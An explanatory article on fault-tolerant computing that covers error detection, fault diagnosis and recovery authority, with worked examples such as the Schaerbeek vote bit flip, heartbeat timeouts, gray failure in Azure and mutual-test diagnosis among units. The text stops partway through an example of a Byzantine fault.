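# Separating error detection, diagnosis and recovery authority in fault-tolerant systems

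## Detection, diagnosis and recovery as separate jobs

Fault tolerance is the ability of a computer system to keep delivering correct service while part of it is faulty. The first electronic computers had unreliable components, so their builders added codes that exposed damaged data, duplicate units whose outputs they compared, triplicate units that voted, and diagnostic routines that located the broken part. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, dates the union of these techniques to 1967, when Avižienis combined fault masking with error detection, diagnosis and recovery in the concept of a fault-tolerant system.

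A fault-tolerant system has three jobs. *Detection* means establishing that an error is present, without identifying its cause. *Diagnosis* means deciding which unit is faulty and what kind of fault it has. Acting on the diagnosis requires *recovery authority*, which is the permission and the technical means to order a recovery action such as a restart, a replacement or a shutdown. The jobs can be divided among several machines, and people can do some of them. *Fault-Tolerant Systems*, an older textbook section, lists detection, diagnosis and correction as distinct functions, and adds that a highly available system can get by with automatic detection alone, because people can find and repair the fault by hand. A deep-space probe must do all three itself because nobody can reach it to make repairs.

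### One flipped bit

In the Belgian federal election of 2003, the electronic voting system in Schaerbeek gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. The size of the error suggests that a single binary digit, or bit, changed in the stored count. Each bit is worth twice the one to its right, and the thirteenth from the right is worth 4,096, so changing it from 0 to 1 adds exactly that many votes without altering any other bit. Officials attributed the error to a "spontaneous random bit inversion", which Next Nature (2017) read as an admission that they did not know the cause. The experts' report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2003) includes a detailed analysis of the source code after the incident. In 2017, an academic named Bhuva proposed solar radiation as the most likely cause.

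*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 attempt by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues to settle the field's vocabulary, distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A *failure* occurs when the service that reaches the user deviates from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

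On Bhuva's account, the fault in Schaerbeek was a momentary radiation strike on the memory. The error was the 1 that it left behind. An error is latent until a check signals it. Nothing had failed yet, and if the program had overwritten the count before using it, nobody would have known. Presumably the program instead read the count and carried the wrong number into a total, which engineers call error propagation. The failure came when the total reached the election officials.

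A failure in one system becomes a fault in the next. A memory chip that returns the wrong digit has failed, and its failure is a fault inside the voting machine. If the machine then reports a wrong total, that failure is an external fault for the election office. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

The wording "adjudged or hypothesized" is deliberately tentative, because every cause has another cause behind it and an investigator has to stop somewhere. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell point out that a repair shop, a developer and a semiconductor physicist will stop in different places. In Schaerbeek, one could blame the radiation, the memory for keeping the wrong digit, or the software for passing on the total, and each answer suggests a different repair. Randell, Lee and Treleaven similarly observed in *Reliability Issues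 in Computing System Design* (1978) that several different changes to a program might each have prevented a given failure, so identifying the fault takes judgment. This is less of a problem for an automatic system, because its diagnosis only has to go as deep as the smallest part it can switch off or replace.

Older texts use these terms differently. *Fault-Tolerant Systems* uses "failure" for physical damage and "fault" for the wrong logical value, which correspond roughly to "fault" and "error" in the 2004 paper.

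### From error signal to repair

Avižienis and colleagues divide what follows detection into error handling, which removes the wrong state, and fault handling, which keeps the cause from producing more errors. Diagnosis is part of fault handling. The table applies their scheme to an imaginary voting machine with one memory cell permanently stuck at 1.

| Step | What happens | In the voting machine |
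|---|---|---|
| Error detection | A check raises an error signal | An extra check bit no longer matches the stored count |
| Error handling: rollback | The system returns to a state that it saved earlier, a checkpoint | The machine reloads the noon count and re-enters the ballots cast since |
| Error handling: compensation | The damaged state holds enough redundancy to remove the error | An error-correcting code recovers the right digit |
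| Error handling: rollforward | The system moves to a new state without detected errors | The machine sets the doubtful count aside for a hand count and opens a fresh one |
| Fault handling: diagnosis | The system identifies and records the location and type of the cause | Tests find a stuck cell in memory chip 3 |
| Fault handling: isolation | The system excludes the faulty component, physically or logically | The machine stops using chip 3 |
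| Fault handling: reconfiguration | The system switches in a spare or reassigns the work | Chip 4 takes over |
| Fault handling: reinitialization | The system checks and records the new configuration | The machine's memory tables now list chip 4 |

Rollback, compensation and rollforward are alternatives, and a system may need only one of them. The four steps of fault handling follow one another.

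Error correction and fault repair are worth separating because a fault can end while its error remains, or persist after the error is corrected. A particle strike is over before any check runs, so only the bit needs correcting. A stuck memory cell will corrupt the next count as well. Randell and colleagues give the example of a database in which replacing a defective program repairs the fault but leaves every wrong record it wrote uncorrected. In their view, most systems have to recover from errors, whereas repairing the fault is very desirable but sometimes unnecessary. Fault repair is also more disruptive. Pelliccione, Muccini and colleagues (2010) explain in *An Introduction to Software Engineering and Fault Tolerance* that fault handling typically requires some part of the system to be inactive during reconfiguration.

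The order of the steps can vary. A system may try rollback first, then rollforward if the error persists. It may also skip error handling and isolate a unit as soon as it detects an error. A simple retry can provide part of the diagnosis with little extra work, because if the same error returns after the system restores an earlier state, the fault is not transient.

Fault masking, the systematic use of compensation, allows recovery without prior diagnosis. Nelson's 1990 review, *Fault-Tolerant Computing*, explains that when two identical processors compute the same total and disagree, the mismatch reveals a fault but doesn't identify the faulty unit, so the system has to interrupt its work for further tests. With a third processor and a voter that passes on the majority answer, an arrangement common in aerospace computers, the output stays correct and the work continues. The voter applies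 the same rule whichever processor is wrong and whatever the cause. But because the output doesn't show the first failure, the system can run for months on two good processors, and the next fault may leave it without a majority. Practical designs therefore also detect the disagreement, and often diagnose and replace the unit that disagreed after the vote has protected the user.

The scheme does not specify who may order each step. Avižienis and colleagues cover authority separately, in their description of a system's environment. They define "administrators" as the humans or other systems with authority to manage, modify, repair and use the system, and a service shutdown as an intentional halt by an authorized entity. Either a person or a program can therefore hold this authority. They also acknowledge that some authorized humans may lack competence or have malicious aims, so the holder of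 authority is another possible point of failure.

### Three meanings of "separate"

An engineer who calls a monitor "separate" from the recovery logic may mean that they are different software or hardware modules with different tasks, that they sit in different *fault containment regions*, or that different people or programs have permission to act. A fault containment region is a part of a system whose faults cannot make parts outside it faulty. These properties are independent, so a design can have separate modules without the other two.

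For example, a small web shop might run on one server, with a program that has three parts: a checker that places a test order every minute, a diagnoser that reads the logs to identify the faulty component, and a restarter. Even if three programmers write these parts in separate files with clean interfaces, the parts are not isolated from each other's faults, and they all have the same permissions. They run in one process and share its memory, so a bug that makes the checker write to the wrong address can corrupt the restarter's list of what to restart. If the process hangs, all three parts hang. They also run under one administrator account, so the operating system will accept a restart command from the checker as readily as from the restarter.

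Moving the restarter to a second machine with its own power supply would put it in a separate containment region for most faults of the first machine. But if both machines share an administrator password, a broken checker can still trigger a restart. Alternatively, the owner might leave everything in one process and have the operating system block any restart that an operator hasn't approved. This divides the permission to restart but doesn't improve containment, because a hung process can't send the request.

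Containment also requires a way to stop bad data at the boundary. Nelson describes designs in which each module either checks everything it receives or checks what it sends and disables its own output when the check fails. In the second design, the interface circuit that should block the output can itself fail.

In a recent aviation case, one organisation made the diagnosis and another had the authority to order action. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, the Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, gives a bit flip from a high-energy particle as the most likely trigger. The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft recovered long before the manufacturer, working on the ground, produced a diagnosis. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical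 to the flight controls, and asked airlines to act immediately. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had the power to compel them. It ordered airlines to install a serviceable elevator aileron computer by 30 November or ground the aircraft, as ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reported. Yet EASA's statement, quoted in AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft*, called a malfunction of that computer only a "possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. EASA acted on Airbus's unfinished diagnosis, which was reasonable with thousands of aircraft in service.

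### Coverage, single points of failure and common causes

*Coverage* is the probability that the system handles a fault successfully, given that the fault has occurred. Missed errors, diagnoses that identify a healthy unit as faulty, and spares that fail to start can all lower it. Reliability calculations are very sensitive to coverage, and Avižienis and colleagues call the lack of it a drastic limit on what fault tolerance can achieve.

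Poor coverage can come from two sources. The fault-tolerance mechanism may contain mistakes, or it may work as designed against faults that differ from the real ones. For example, the designer may have expected a broken unit to stop sending output, but it sends wrong values instead. A partial remedy is to assume the worst and design for Byzantine failures, in which a broken unit gives different answers to different recipients. This requires more redundancy and more complicated machinery, and the added complexity can make the whole system less dependable than before.

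A *single point of failure* is an element whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Redundancy tends to create new ones. Nelson notes that voters and comparators, though typically much more reliable than the modules they protect, are still potential single points of failure. Designers can triplicate the voter too and place one copy at the input of each module in the next stage, so that the later vote masks the failure of any one voter.

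A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several supposedly independent elements from one shared cause. Three processors might share a power supply or, less obviously, the same program. Identical copies work well against physical faults, assuming that hardware components fail independently. They don't protect against a bug that the same input triggers every time, because all three copies produce the same wrong answer and the voter passes it on as unanimous. The usual solution is design diversity, in which separate teams build different versions of the same function. Dionysius Lardner described a similar idea in 1834, when writing about Babbage's calculating engine. He recommended having separate "computers" do the same calculation, and thought the check "still more decisive if they make their computations by different methods".

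### Who protects the protection?

Voters, checkers and recovery programs are subject to hardware faults and programming errors, like the rest of the system. Avižienis and colleagues call fault tolerance a recursive concept because its mechanisms need protection against the faults that might affect them. Their examples of such protection are replicated voters, self-checking checkers, and "stable" memory for recovery programs and their data. A detector can also miss a real failure or raise an alarm when nothing has failed.

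The distinction matters in practice. Pelliccione and colleagues attribute a substantial part of system failures to mistakes in the fault-tolerance mechanisms themselves. They trace the loss of the Ariane 5 launcher to the improper handling of an exception, a software signal that something abnormal has happened. They also read the interim report on the North American blackout of August 2003 as mostly describing badly designed fault tolerance, with poor diagnosis, failed alarm systems, components that took longer to recover than estimated, and recoveries that left out components they needed to include.

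Separating detection, diagnosis and recovery adds components that themselves need protection from faults. A separate monitor may survive the fault it is meant to detect, which a monitor inside the faulty unit often cannot. But the separate monitor can also fail, its link can lose messages, and the recipient of an order may be unable to verify it. Whether the separation helps a given design depends on whether the separate part keeps working correctly under the faults that actually occur, and on whether the element that gives the final order has become the new single point of failure.

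## How errors are detected, and from where

A faulty computer can give wrong answers or stop answering, and few detectors catch both. Amel Solouki, Angizi and Violante (2024), in *Dependability in Embedded Systems*, distinguish silent data corruption, in which a program finishes with a wrong result, from functional interrupts, in which the processor hangs or crashes. A single flipped bit in a data register may corrupt the output, while one in a control register can freeze the machine. Most fault-tolerance methods address corruption. Lockstep, in which identical processors run the same program in sync, is one of the few that cover both.

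### Error-detecting codes

An error-detecting code adds extra bits to data so that an accidental change usually turns a valid pattern into an invalid one. The simplest is parity. The word 1011 has three 1s, so the system stores an extra 1 to make the number of 1s even. If a later count is odd, at least one bit has flipped. A parity bit would have exposed a single flipped bit in Schaerbeek, but not two, because the number of 1s would still have been even.

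The number of wrong bits a code can detect depends on its Hamming distance, the smallest number of positions in which two valid words differ. Detecting *d* wrong bits requires a distance of *d* + 1, so that *d* flips can't turn one valid word into another. Correcting *c* wrong bits requires 2*c* + 1, so that the damaged word stays closer to the original than to any other valid word. *Fault-Tolerant Computing: An Overview* (Iyer, Patel and colleagues, 1991) reports that fast memories mostly use codes that correct one wrong bit and detect two. These codes suit the hardware because most memory chips supply only one bit of each word, so a dead chip damages only that bit. Other codes protect communication links and disks. Arithmetic codes, which the STAR spacecraft computer used, protect adders and multipliers.

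A code on stored data only shows whether the data has changed since the machine encoded it. If a program computes the wrong total, the memory adds a correct parity bit to it and every later check passes. The checking circuit can also fail, and it shares the machine's power and usually its clock, so designers have built self-checking circuits with coded outputs. Under any fault of the kinds the designer specified, a valid input to such a circuit produces either the correct output or an invalid one, and at least one normal input produces an invalid output, which reveals the fault.

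Codes can also check a whole calculation. Suppose a machine multiplies two tables of numbers and the correct result has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Before multiplying, the program adds a row of column sums to the first table and a column of row sums to the second. The multiplication then produces both the result and the sums it should have, which are 41 and 93 for the rows and 62 and 72 for the columns. If a faulty processor returns 52 instead of 50, the second row and the second column no longer match their sums. The wrong entry is where they cross, and 93 − 43 gives the correct value. Iyer and colleagues report that such methods detected 90–95% of errors on one type of parallel computer and increased running time by 10–15%.

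### Comparison and plausibility checks

Comparing two copies of a computation requires no knowledge of what the right answer looks like. Stratus, a computer manufacturer, put a pair of microprocessors on each of two boards. A mismatch within a pair shows which board is faulty, and the other board can continue. Comparison detects any fault that affects the copies differently, including one that stops only one of them, but misses faults that affect both alike, such as a bug in the program they share.

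The copies also need to keep time with each other. In *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, published by NASA, Butler (2008) points out that processors without synchronised clocks read their sensors at slightly different moments, so healthy copies produce slightly different results. The designer must therefore choose how much disagreement to allow. A tight threshold causes false alarms and a loose one hides faults, and finding a good value takes extensive testing. A common clock solves this, but its failure can stop both copies at once.

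Another method uses less hardware by running the calculation twice on the same unit. This exposes transient faults, but a permanently broken adder may give the same wrong answer both times. One remedy is to shift the numbers a few binary places to the left for the second run and then shift the result back, so that the broken part of the adder affects a different digit.

Plausibility checks compare a result with what the programmer knows about the application. A vote-counting program, for example, could reject any candidate's total that exceeds the number of ballots. An error that added 4,096 votes would always fail this check in a polling station with 2,000 ballots, but might well pass in a district with 50,000. The check works whatever the cause of the error, so it can catch a bug that two identical copies of a program share, but it misses any wrong result that is still plausible. It is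 usually a few extra lines in the program it checks, so it shares that program's processor and memory and never runs if the program hangs first. De Florio (2016), in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*, still considers checks in the application indispensable, because tolerating faults in one layer of a system does not protect the system from faults that arise in another.

### Watchdog timers and heartbeats

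A watchdog timer is a register that counts down to zero. While the processor works normally, its operating system keeps resetting the count. If the count reaches zero, the timer forces the processor to a fixed restart address. This catches a processor that has jumped to a meaningless part of memory. The program can't report this error itself because it is no longer running. With a 200-millisecond countdown, a complete hang lasts at most 200 milliseconds before the restart.

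A watchdog timer can't detect a fault if the program computes nonsense but keeps resetting the timer, or if the useful part of the program has hung while the resetting code still runs. If the timer runs on the processor's clock, it stops when that clock stops. Butler considers protection against failures of the watchdog itself the most important issue, since a defective watchdog might restart a healthy processor or never restart a hung one.

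With heartbeats, the timer runs on another machine. The monitored machine sends an "I'm alive" message at regular intervals, and the monitor suspects a crash if none arrives within a set timeout. Some monitors instead send a query and wait for the reply. The monitor has its own processor, clock and power supply, so it keeps running when the monitored machine crashes. But it depends on a network that can delay or lose messages, and it misses any fault that leaves the heartbeat sender running.

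### Why a silent machine may only be slow

A network is asynchronous if nothing limits how long a message takes, how far clocks drift or how long a machine takes to run one step of its program. If a monitor in such a network has received nothing from another machine for ten seconds, that machine may have crashed, or its last heartbeat may arrive in the eleventh second. The monitor has received the same messages in both cases, so no rule based on those messages can tell the cases apart. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the delay has no limit.

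Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), trace a well-known impossibility result to this difficulty. In an asynchronous network where even one machine may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the machines agree on a value. They got around this by allowing the detector to make mistakes and specifying which mistakes are tolerable. Completeness specifies which crashes the detector must catch, and accuracy limits its false suspicions. They define a "correct" process as one that never crashes.

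| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Eventually, every correct process permanently suspects every crashed process |
| Weak completeness | Eventually, at least one correct process permanently suspects each crashed process |
| Strong accuracy | No process suspects another before it crashes |
| Weak accuracy | There is at least one correct process that no process ever suspects |
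| Eventual strong accuracy | After some point in time, no correct process suspects any other correct process |
| Eventual weak accuracy | After some point in time, no correct process suspects one particular correct process |

A detector can trivially achieve strong completeness alone by suspecting every process forever, or strong accuracy alone by never suspecting any. Chandra and Toueg showed that weak completeness with eventual weak accuracy is enough for agreement if a majority of the processes are correct.

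They also describe a simple timeout scheme. If a heartbeat arrives from a suspected process, the monitor withdraws the suspicion and lengthens its timeout for that process. In a truly asynchronous network, delays could keep outgrowing the timeout, but in practice the false suspicions usually stop for long enough to finish the task. If they don't, an agreement procedure of this kind may never reach a decision, but it won't produce two conflicting decisions. This guarantee holds because a suspicion by itself does no damage, which isn't true in a system that kills the machines it suspects.

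### Choosing a timeout

Suppose a shop's server sends a heartbeat every second and the monitor records four silences in a month. The server pauses for 4 seconds to free memory, crashes and restarts within 6 seconds, loses contact with the monitor for 8 seconds because the network is congested, and finally crashes and does not restart.

| Timeout | 4 s pause | 6 s crash and restart | 8 s network delay | Permanent crash |
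|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | False suspicion | Detected | False suspicion | Detected after 3 s |
| 5 s | No alarm | Detected | False suspicion | Detected after 5 s |
| 7 s | No alarm | Missed | False suspicion | Detected after 7 s |
| 10 s | No alarm | Missed | No alarm | Detected after 10 s |

No timeout classifies all four cases correctly, because the short crash ends sooner than the harmless network delay. In Chandra and Toueg's model, crashed processes never restart, so a long timeout delays detection but doesn't prevent it. Real servers can restart before a long timeout expires, and the crash then goes undetected. This matters if the server lost unsaved orders.

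Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, measured this trade-off on PlanetLab, a research network. (◇P stands for detectors with strong completeness and eventual strong accuracy.) One machine monitored three others, and the four were in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. The researchers recorded heartbeats for 24 hours in each setting and replayed them through ten detection algorithms, with and without simulated crashes. They ran three more algorithms live. At ten heartbeats a second and without crashes, the lowest rate of false suspicions was about seven a second when algorithms had to react within 100 milliseconds. It fell to one every 21 seconds when they were allowed 200 milliseconds, one every three minutes with half a second, and one every 80 minutes with two seconds.

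Even a long timeout can report a crash that didn't happen. In one recording of heartbeats sent every 10 milliseconds, 99.9% of the gaps between heartbeats were below 68 milliseconds, but the longest was 219.7 seconds, even though the machine had not crashed. A timeout long enough to ignore that gap would leave a real crash undetected for more than three and a half minutes.

No algorithm was best in every setting. Some of them, the accrual detectors, output a level of suspicion that rises as the silence lasts, and leave each application to decide what threshold to act on. A program that only has to send its next request elsewhere can act on a weak suspicion, while one about to start a resource-intensive recovery can wait for a stronger one.

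### Gray failure

In all these measurements a machine either works or has crashed, but many real faults leave a machine partly working. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, drew on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and concluded that such faults caused most of them. They describe a system as a core that does the work, an observer that gathers information about its health, and a reactor that takes recovery actions. Applications that use the system have their own evidence of its health, such as how long their requests take. A gray failure occurs when at least one application finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. The reactor depends on the observer, so no recovery starts.

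In one Azure case, virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical host) had severe network problems from causes such as a driver bug, but their remote manager kept receiving their heartbeats. An agent on the host collected the heartbeats through a local call and forwarded them over the host's working connection, so they never crossed the broken path. Recovery did not start until a customer complained.

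Misleading data can have the same effect. An Azure storage server was running out of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the storage manager, which kept sending it data until it crashed. The server rebooted, looked healthy and received more data. After several rounds, a failure detector had the server taken out of service, which put more load on the remaining servers until they began to fail in the same way. According to *SpraySense* (2026), monitoring that relies on a network switch's own packet counters can also miss a gray failure, because the failure doesn't necessarily show up in them.

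Redundancy can make a gray failure affect more requests. The network routes traffic around a switch that stops completely, but when a switch silently drops some packets, its neighbours usually don't detect the fault and keep using it. If a request fans out to *m* servers through *n* equivalent switches, the probability that it crosses the bad one is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With 4 switches and 20 servers this is 99.7%, so one bad switch can delay almost every request. Adding switches also makes it more likely that at least one is bad.

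Many of these faults get worse until even the observer detects them. A memory leak, for instance, first has no visible effect, then slows users down, and finally crashes the machine. The heartbeat monitor detects the failure only after the crash, which is too late to be of much use.

A monitor should therefore exercise the same path as the users. For the virtual machines, this would mean reading network counters inside them. For the network, it could mean sending test messages between servers and timing them, although too many tests add load to a system that is already degraded. A provider can't reproduce what every customer does, so what it measures will still differ somewhat from what customers experience.

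Choosing where to place a monitor also involves a compromise. Huang and colleagues warn that a monitor close to the core has a limited view, while one close to the applications may detect a fault late because the system's own fault tolerance hides it at first. They favour an independent layer outside the core that can pool reports from many components and stays connected to the observer or the reactor. In the virtual machine case, the manager was already on a separate computer but still missed the fault because its information came by the wrong route.

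### Checks inside and outside the process

The opposite approach is to put the monitor inside the program. An incident in ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed programs use to coordinate their work, shows why this is attractive. Lou, Huang and Smith (2020) recount in the slides for their study that users could read data, but their writes timed out for more than ten minutes. When the engineer on call sent the standard health query, "RUOK", the server answered "IMOK". A thread had blocked in the middle of a write while holding a lock on part of the data, but the code that answered the health query didn't need that lock.

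*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* examined 100 cases in which part of a process had stopped working properly while the process stayed alive. The cases came from the bug reports of five widely used systems, including ZooKeeper and the Apache web server, with 20 from each. In 48 cases some function was stuck, in 17 it was very slow, and in 15 the program silently lost data or gave wrong results. Particular inputs, conditions in the production environment or faults in other processes triggered 71 of the 100 cases, so a test request with a fixed input could easily miss the problem. All the cases came from tickets marked critical, so these figures describe serious reported bugs and not all partial failures. Such bugs also survive extensive testing. In *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems*, Wu, Pan and Huang (2024)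 found 20 new ones by injecting faults into the latest releases of six popular systems.

Lou and colleagues then built OmegaGen, a tool that generates internal checks from a program's source code. It searches the code for loops that run continuously and picks out the operations most likely to fail in production, such as writing to a disk or waiting for a lock. It discards most of the rest and turns the selected operations into small checkers. The checkers run alongside the program and repeat these operations with copies of its current data. They write to a test file in the same directory to avoid damaging the real one. If an operation returns an error or exceeds a time limit, 4 seconds by default, the checker runs again to confirm the problem before raising an alarm.

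The team reproduced 22 real partial failures in six systems. The generated checks detected 20 of them, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds. The best hand-written detector they tried caught 11. The difference is large, but 22 cases is a small sample, and the team had studied failures of this kind to design the tool.

The checkers deliberately run in the same process and memory as the program, so that the same full disk or long pause affects them too. However, a crash of the process also ends the checks. An external monitor can detect this by treating the absence of reports as an alarm, but that again requires choosing a timeout. Tests built into hardware have comparable limits. Butler writes that they are commonly required to detect 98% of possible faults and that most also produce false alarms, so designers of safety-critical systems don't usually rely on them as the first line of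 defence.

Silent wrong results remain hard to detect from either position. OmegaGen's checkers rely on an operation returning an error or taking too long, so they miss cases where a program promptly stores the wrong data. OmegaGen lets developers add their own assertions to catch such cases, but they must know what a correct result looks like.

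## How a system works out which part is faulty

Suppose two computers, A and B, get 50 and 52 from the same calculation, and each reports the other as faulty. The system has detected an error, but it can't diagnose which computer is faulty without more evidence, because the computers would make the same reports whichever one was at fault. That evidence could be a self-test that one computer fails, a plausibility check that rules out 52, or the result from a third computer. But the third computer may be faulty too, so its result also needs checking.

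### Units that test one another

*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966; journal version 1967) models this problem mathematically. A system consists of *n* units that can test one another. A test gives 0 if the tester finds the other unit healthy and 1 if it finds it faulty. The model assumes that a healthy tester is always right, while a faulty one can give either result regardless of the state of the unit it tests. The complete set of results is the *syndrome*. Given a limit *t* on how many units are faulty, diagnosis succeeds if only one set of faulty units could have produced the syndrome.

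The smallest useful example is a ring of three units in which A tests B, B tests C and C tests A. If at most one unit is faulty, its test result is unreliable and the healthy units' results are correct, so each possible faulty unit can lead to two patterns of test results.

| Faulty unit | A tests B | B tests C | C tests A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
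| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All six patterns are different, so each one identifies a single faulty unit. The faulty unit is the one accused by a unit that itself passed a test. In the second row, for example, A accuses B and C accuses A. C passed its test and A failed, so A is the faulty unit.

The table leaves out two of the eight patterns that three results can form. If all three results are 0, no unit is faulty. If all three are 1, at least two units are faulty, because a single fault can't produce that pattern. Other double faults are harder to notice. If A and B are both faulty, they can produce the last pattern in the table, in which A reports B as healthy and B reports C as faulty. The system would then remove C, the only healthy unit.

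### How many units, and who tests whom

Preparata and colleagues proved that identifying up to *t* faulty units requires at least 2*t* + 1 units in total. Four units, for example, aren't enough to identify two faults. If the units form two pairs, and each unit passes its partner but fails both units in the other pair, either pair could be the faulty one. The test results can't distinguish the two cases, just as a disagreement between two computers doesn't reveal which one is wrong.

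With 2*t* + 1 units, of which at most *t* are faulty, diagnosis is always possible if every unit tests every other. Suppose some of the units form a loop in which each one passes the next. A healthy unit passes only healthy ones, so if any unit in the loop is healthy, they all are. A loop of more than *t* units must include a healthy one, so all its members are healthy. Such a loop always exists, because at least *t* + 1 units are healthy and they all pass one another. Their test results for the remaining units then identify every faulty one.

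If the units don't all test each other, at least *t* others must test each unit for the system to diagnose up to *t* faulty units. With fewer testers, all of them could be faulty at once, leaving no reliable evidence about the unit they tested. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) shows that this condition and a total of at least 2*t* + 1 units are sufficient if no two units test each other. It also gives the exact conditions for systems where units may test each other. One design meets both minimums by putting 2*t* + 1 units in a circle and having each test the next *t*. For two faults this takes five units and ten tests.

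A system that can make repairs one at a time needs fewer tests. In a ring of five units where each tests only the next, the results may prove that unit 1 is faulty without settling whether unit 2 is. The system can replace unit 1 and run the tests again. Preparata and colleagues call this sequential diagnosis and give a design that uses *n* + 2*t* − 2 tests for *n* units and up to *t* faults. For 14 units and up to six faults, that's 24 tests, compared with at least 84 to find all the faulty units at once.

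The assumption that a healthy tester is always right is strong, since real tests miss some faults. Tests also take time away from useful work. *Online Diagnosis and Recovery* (Serafini, Bondavalli and Suri, 2007) describes a method that replaces separate tests with the messages the units already exchange on a fixed schedule. If a message is missing, late or garbled, the receiver records an error against its sender. The units then share these records and analyse them together.

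### Telling transient faults from permanent ones

Once the system has identified the faulty unit, it still has to work out whether the fault is temporary or permanent. A unit hit by radiation is fit for use as soon as the system has corrected the data, but one with a burnt-out transistor will keep making errors. A single error report looks the same in both cases. While planning a successor to SIFT, a flight computer that kept tables of its processors' errors, Levitt, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz noted in *Distributed Avionic Computers* (1983) that a system has to infer the difference from the pattern and frequency of reports.

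In many computers, most errors come from transient faults. *Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults* (Pizza, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) cites published measurements ranging from 4 to 1,000 transient faults for every permanent one.

The simplest filter counts consecutive errors. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (2025) describes a voter that chooses among several input units for a control system. The voter adds 1 to a unit's count each cycle the unit looks faulty and resets the count to zero if the fault clears. When the count reaches a preset limit, the voter permanently isolates the unit.

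This works less well for an intermittent fault, such as a loose connector, because every correct cycle erases the record. *Threshold-based mechanisms to discriminate transient from intermittent faults* (Chiaradonna, Di Giandomenico and Grandoni, 2000) analysed a family of counters called alpha-count, which gradually reduce the weight of old errors. In the usual version, each unit's score starts at 0. An error adds 1 to the score, and a correct round multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1. The system diagnoses a permanent or intermittent fault when the score exceeds a threshold. The table below uses the example settings from *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016), a factor of 0.4 and a threshold of 3.

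| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit hit once by radiation | Error | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Alpha-count score | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Unit with a loose connector | Error | Error | Correct | Error | Error | Error |
| Alpha-count score | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Consecutive errors | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The system diagnoses the loose connector in round 6. A counter with a limit of four consecutive errors would still leave the unit in service at that point. Both methods would catch a constant fault in round 4.

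*Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) cites a 1997 proof by Bondavalli and colleagues that the score of a unit with a permanent or intermittent fault eventually reaches any finite threshold. That can take a long time, and it depends on errors sometimes coming close together. With the settings above, a unit that was wrong every second round would never score more than about 1.7. With a factor of 0.9, its score would reach the threshold in round 7, at its fourth error, but unrelated transient errors would also add up for longer.

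The length of a round matters too. Serafini and colleagues point out that a system that checks very often detects the same transient fault several times and may isolate a healthy unit, while checking rarely slows diagnosis and makes a second fault more likely in the meantime. However, Butler cites a finding that waiting even a few minutes to declare a fault permanent doesn't degrade the reliability of a typical system of replicated processors.

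### Keeping the diagnosis apart from the decision

Pizza and colleagues calculate the probability that a unit is permanently faulty and use Bayes' rule to update it after every test. This shows how sure the system is, which a yes-or-no threshold doesn't. Suppose that after one error the odds are 100 to 1 that the fault was transient. A permanently faulty unit fails 90% of tests, while a healthy one fails one test in a thousand because of a new transient fault. If the unit fails its next test, the odds of a permanent fault become 1 × 0.9 to 100 × 0.001, or 9 to 1, so the probability rises from about 1% to 90%. If it passes, the probability falls to about 0.1%.

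The probability that the unit is faulty never falls to zero, however many tests it passes. It may have become faulty since the last few tests, or it may have a fault that the tests can't detect. The method also needs reasonable estimates of how often each kind of fault occurs and how often the tests miss it. In their example, Pizza and colleagues assume that errors don't spread from one module to another, which isn't true of every system.

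They argue for using probabilities mainly because diagnosis and action depend on different things. The test results determine how likely it is that the unit is faulty. Whether to replace it also depends on how many spares are left and what the system is doing. At a probability of 30%, a spacecraft with ten spares might replace the unit immediately, while one with a single spare might wait for another test. Serafini and colleagues likewise separate the diagnosis from the decision to isolate a unit. The separation seems useful even when both jobs run on the same computer, because engineers can then change the replacement policy without changing the diagnosis.

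### A unit that behaves differently towards different peers

The 1966 model allows a faulty unit to give any verdict on others, but assumes that it fails every test by a healthy unit. A unit with a Byzantine fault may behave correctly towards one peer and incorrectly towards another. In the ring of three, suppose A is faulty but behaves correctly when C tests it, and then falsely accuses B. The pattern is 1, 0, 0, which the table attributes to B, so the system removes a healthy unit even though only one unit is faulty.

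Counting accusations doesn't reliably identify the faulty unit. Suppose A is faulty and sends good messages to C but garbled ones to B. B accuses A, and A accuses B. C has received good messages from both and can't tell which accusation is true, so each unit has one accusation against it. If C also treats B's complaint as a false alarm and counts it against B, the healthy unit has two accusations against it and the faulty one has only one.

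Butler gives an example in which the faulty computer doesn't even have to report another as faulty. Three computers exchange sensor readings, and each uses the middle value. The two healthy ones read 176 and 177, a normal difference. The faulty one reads 107 but sends 207 to one healthy computer and 7 to the other.

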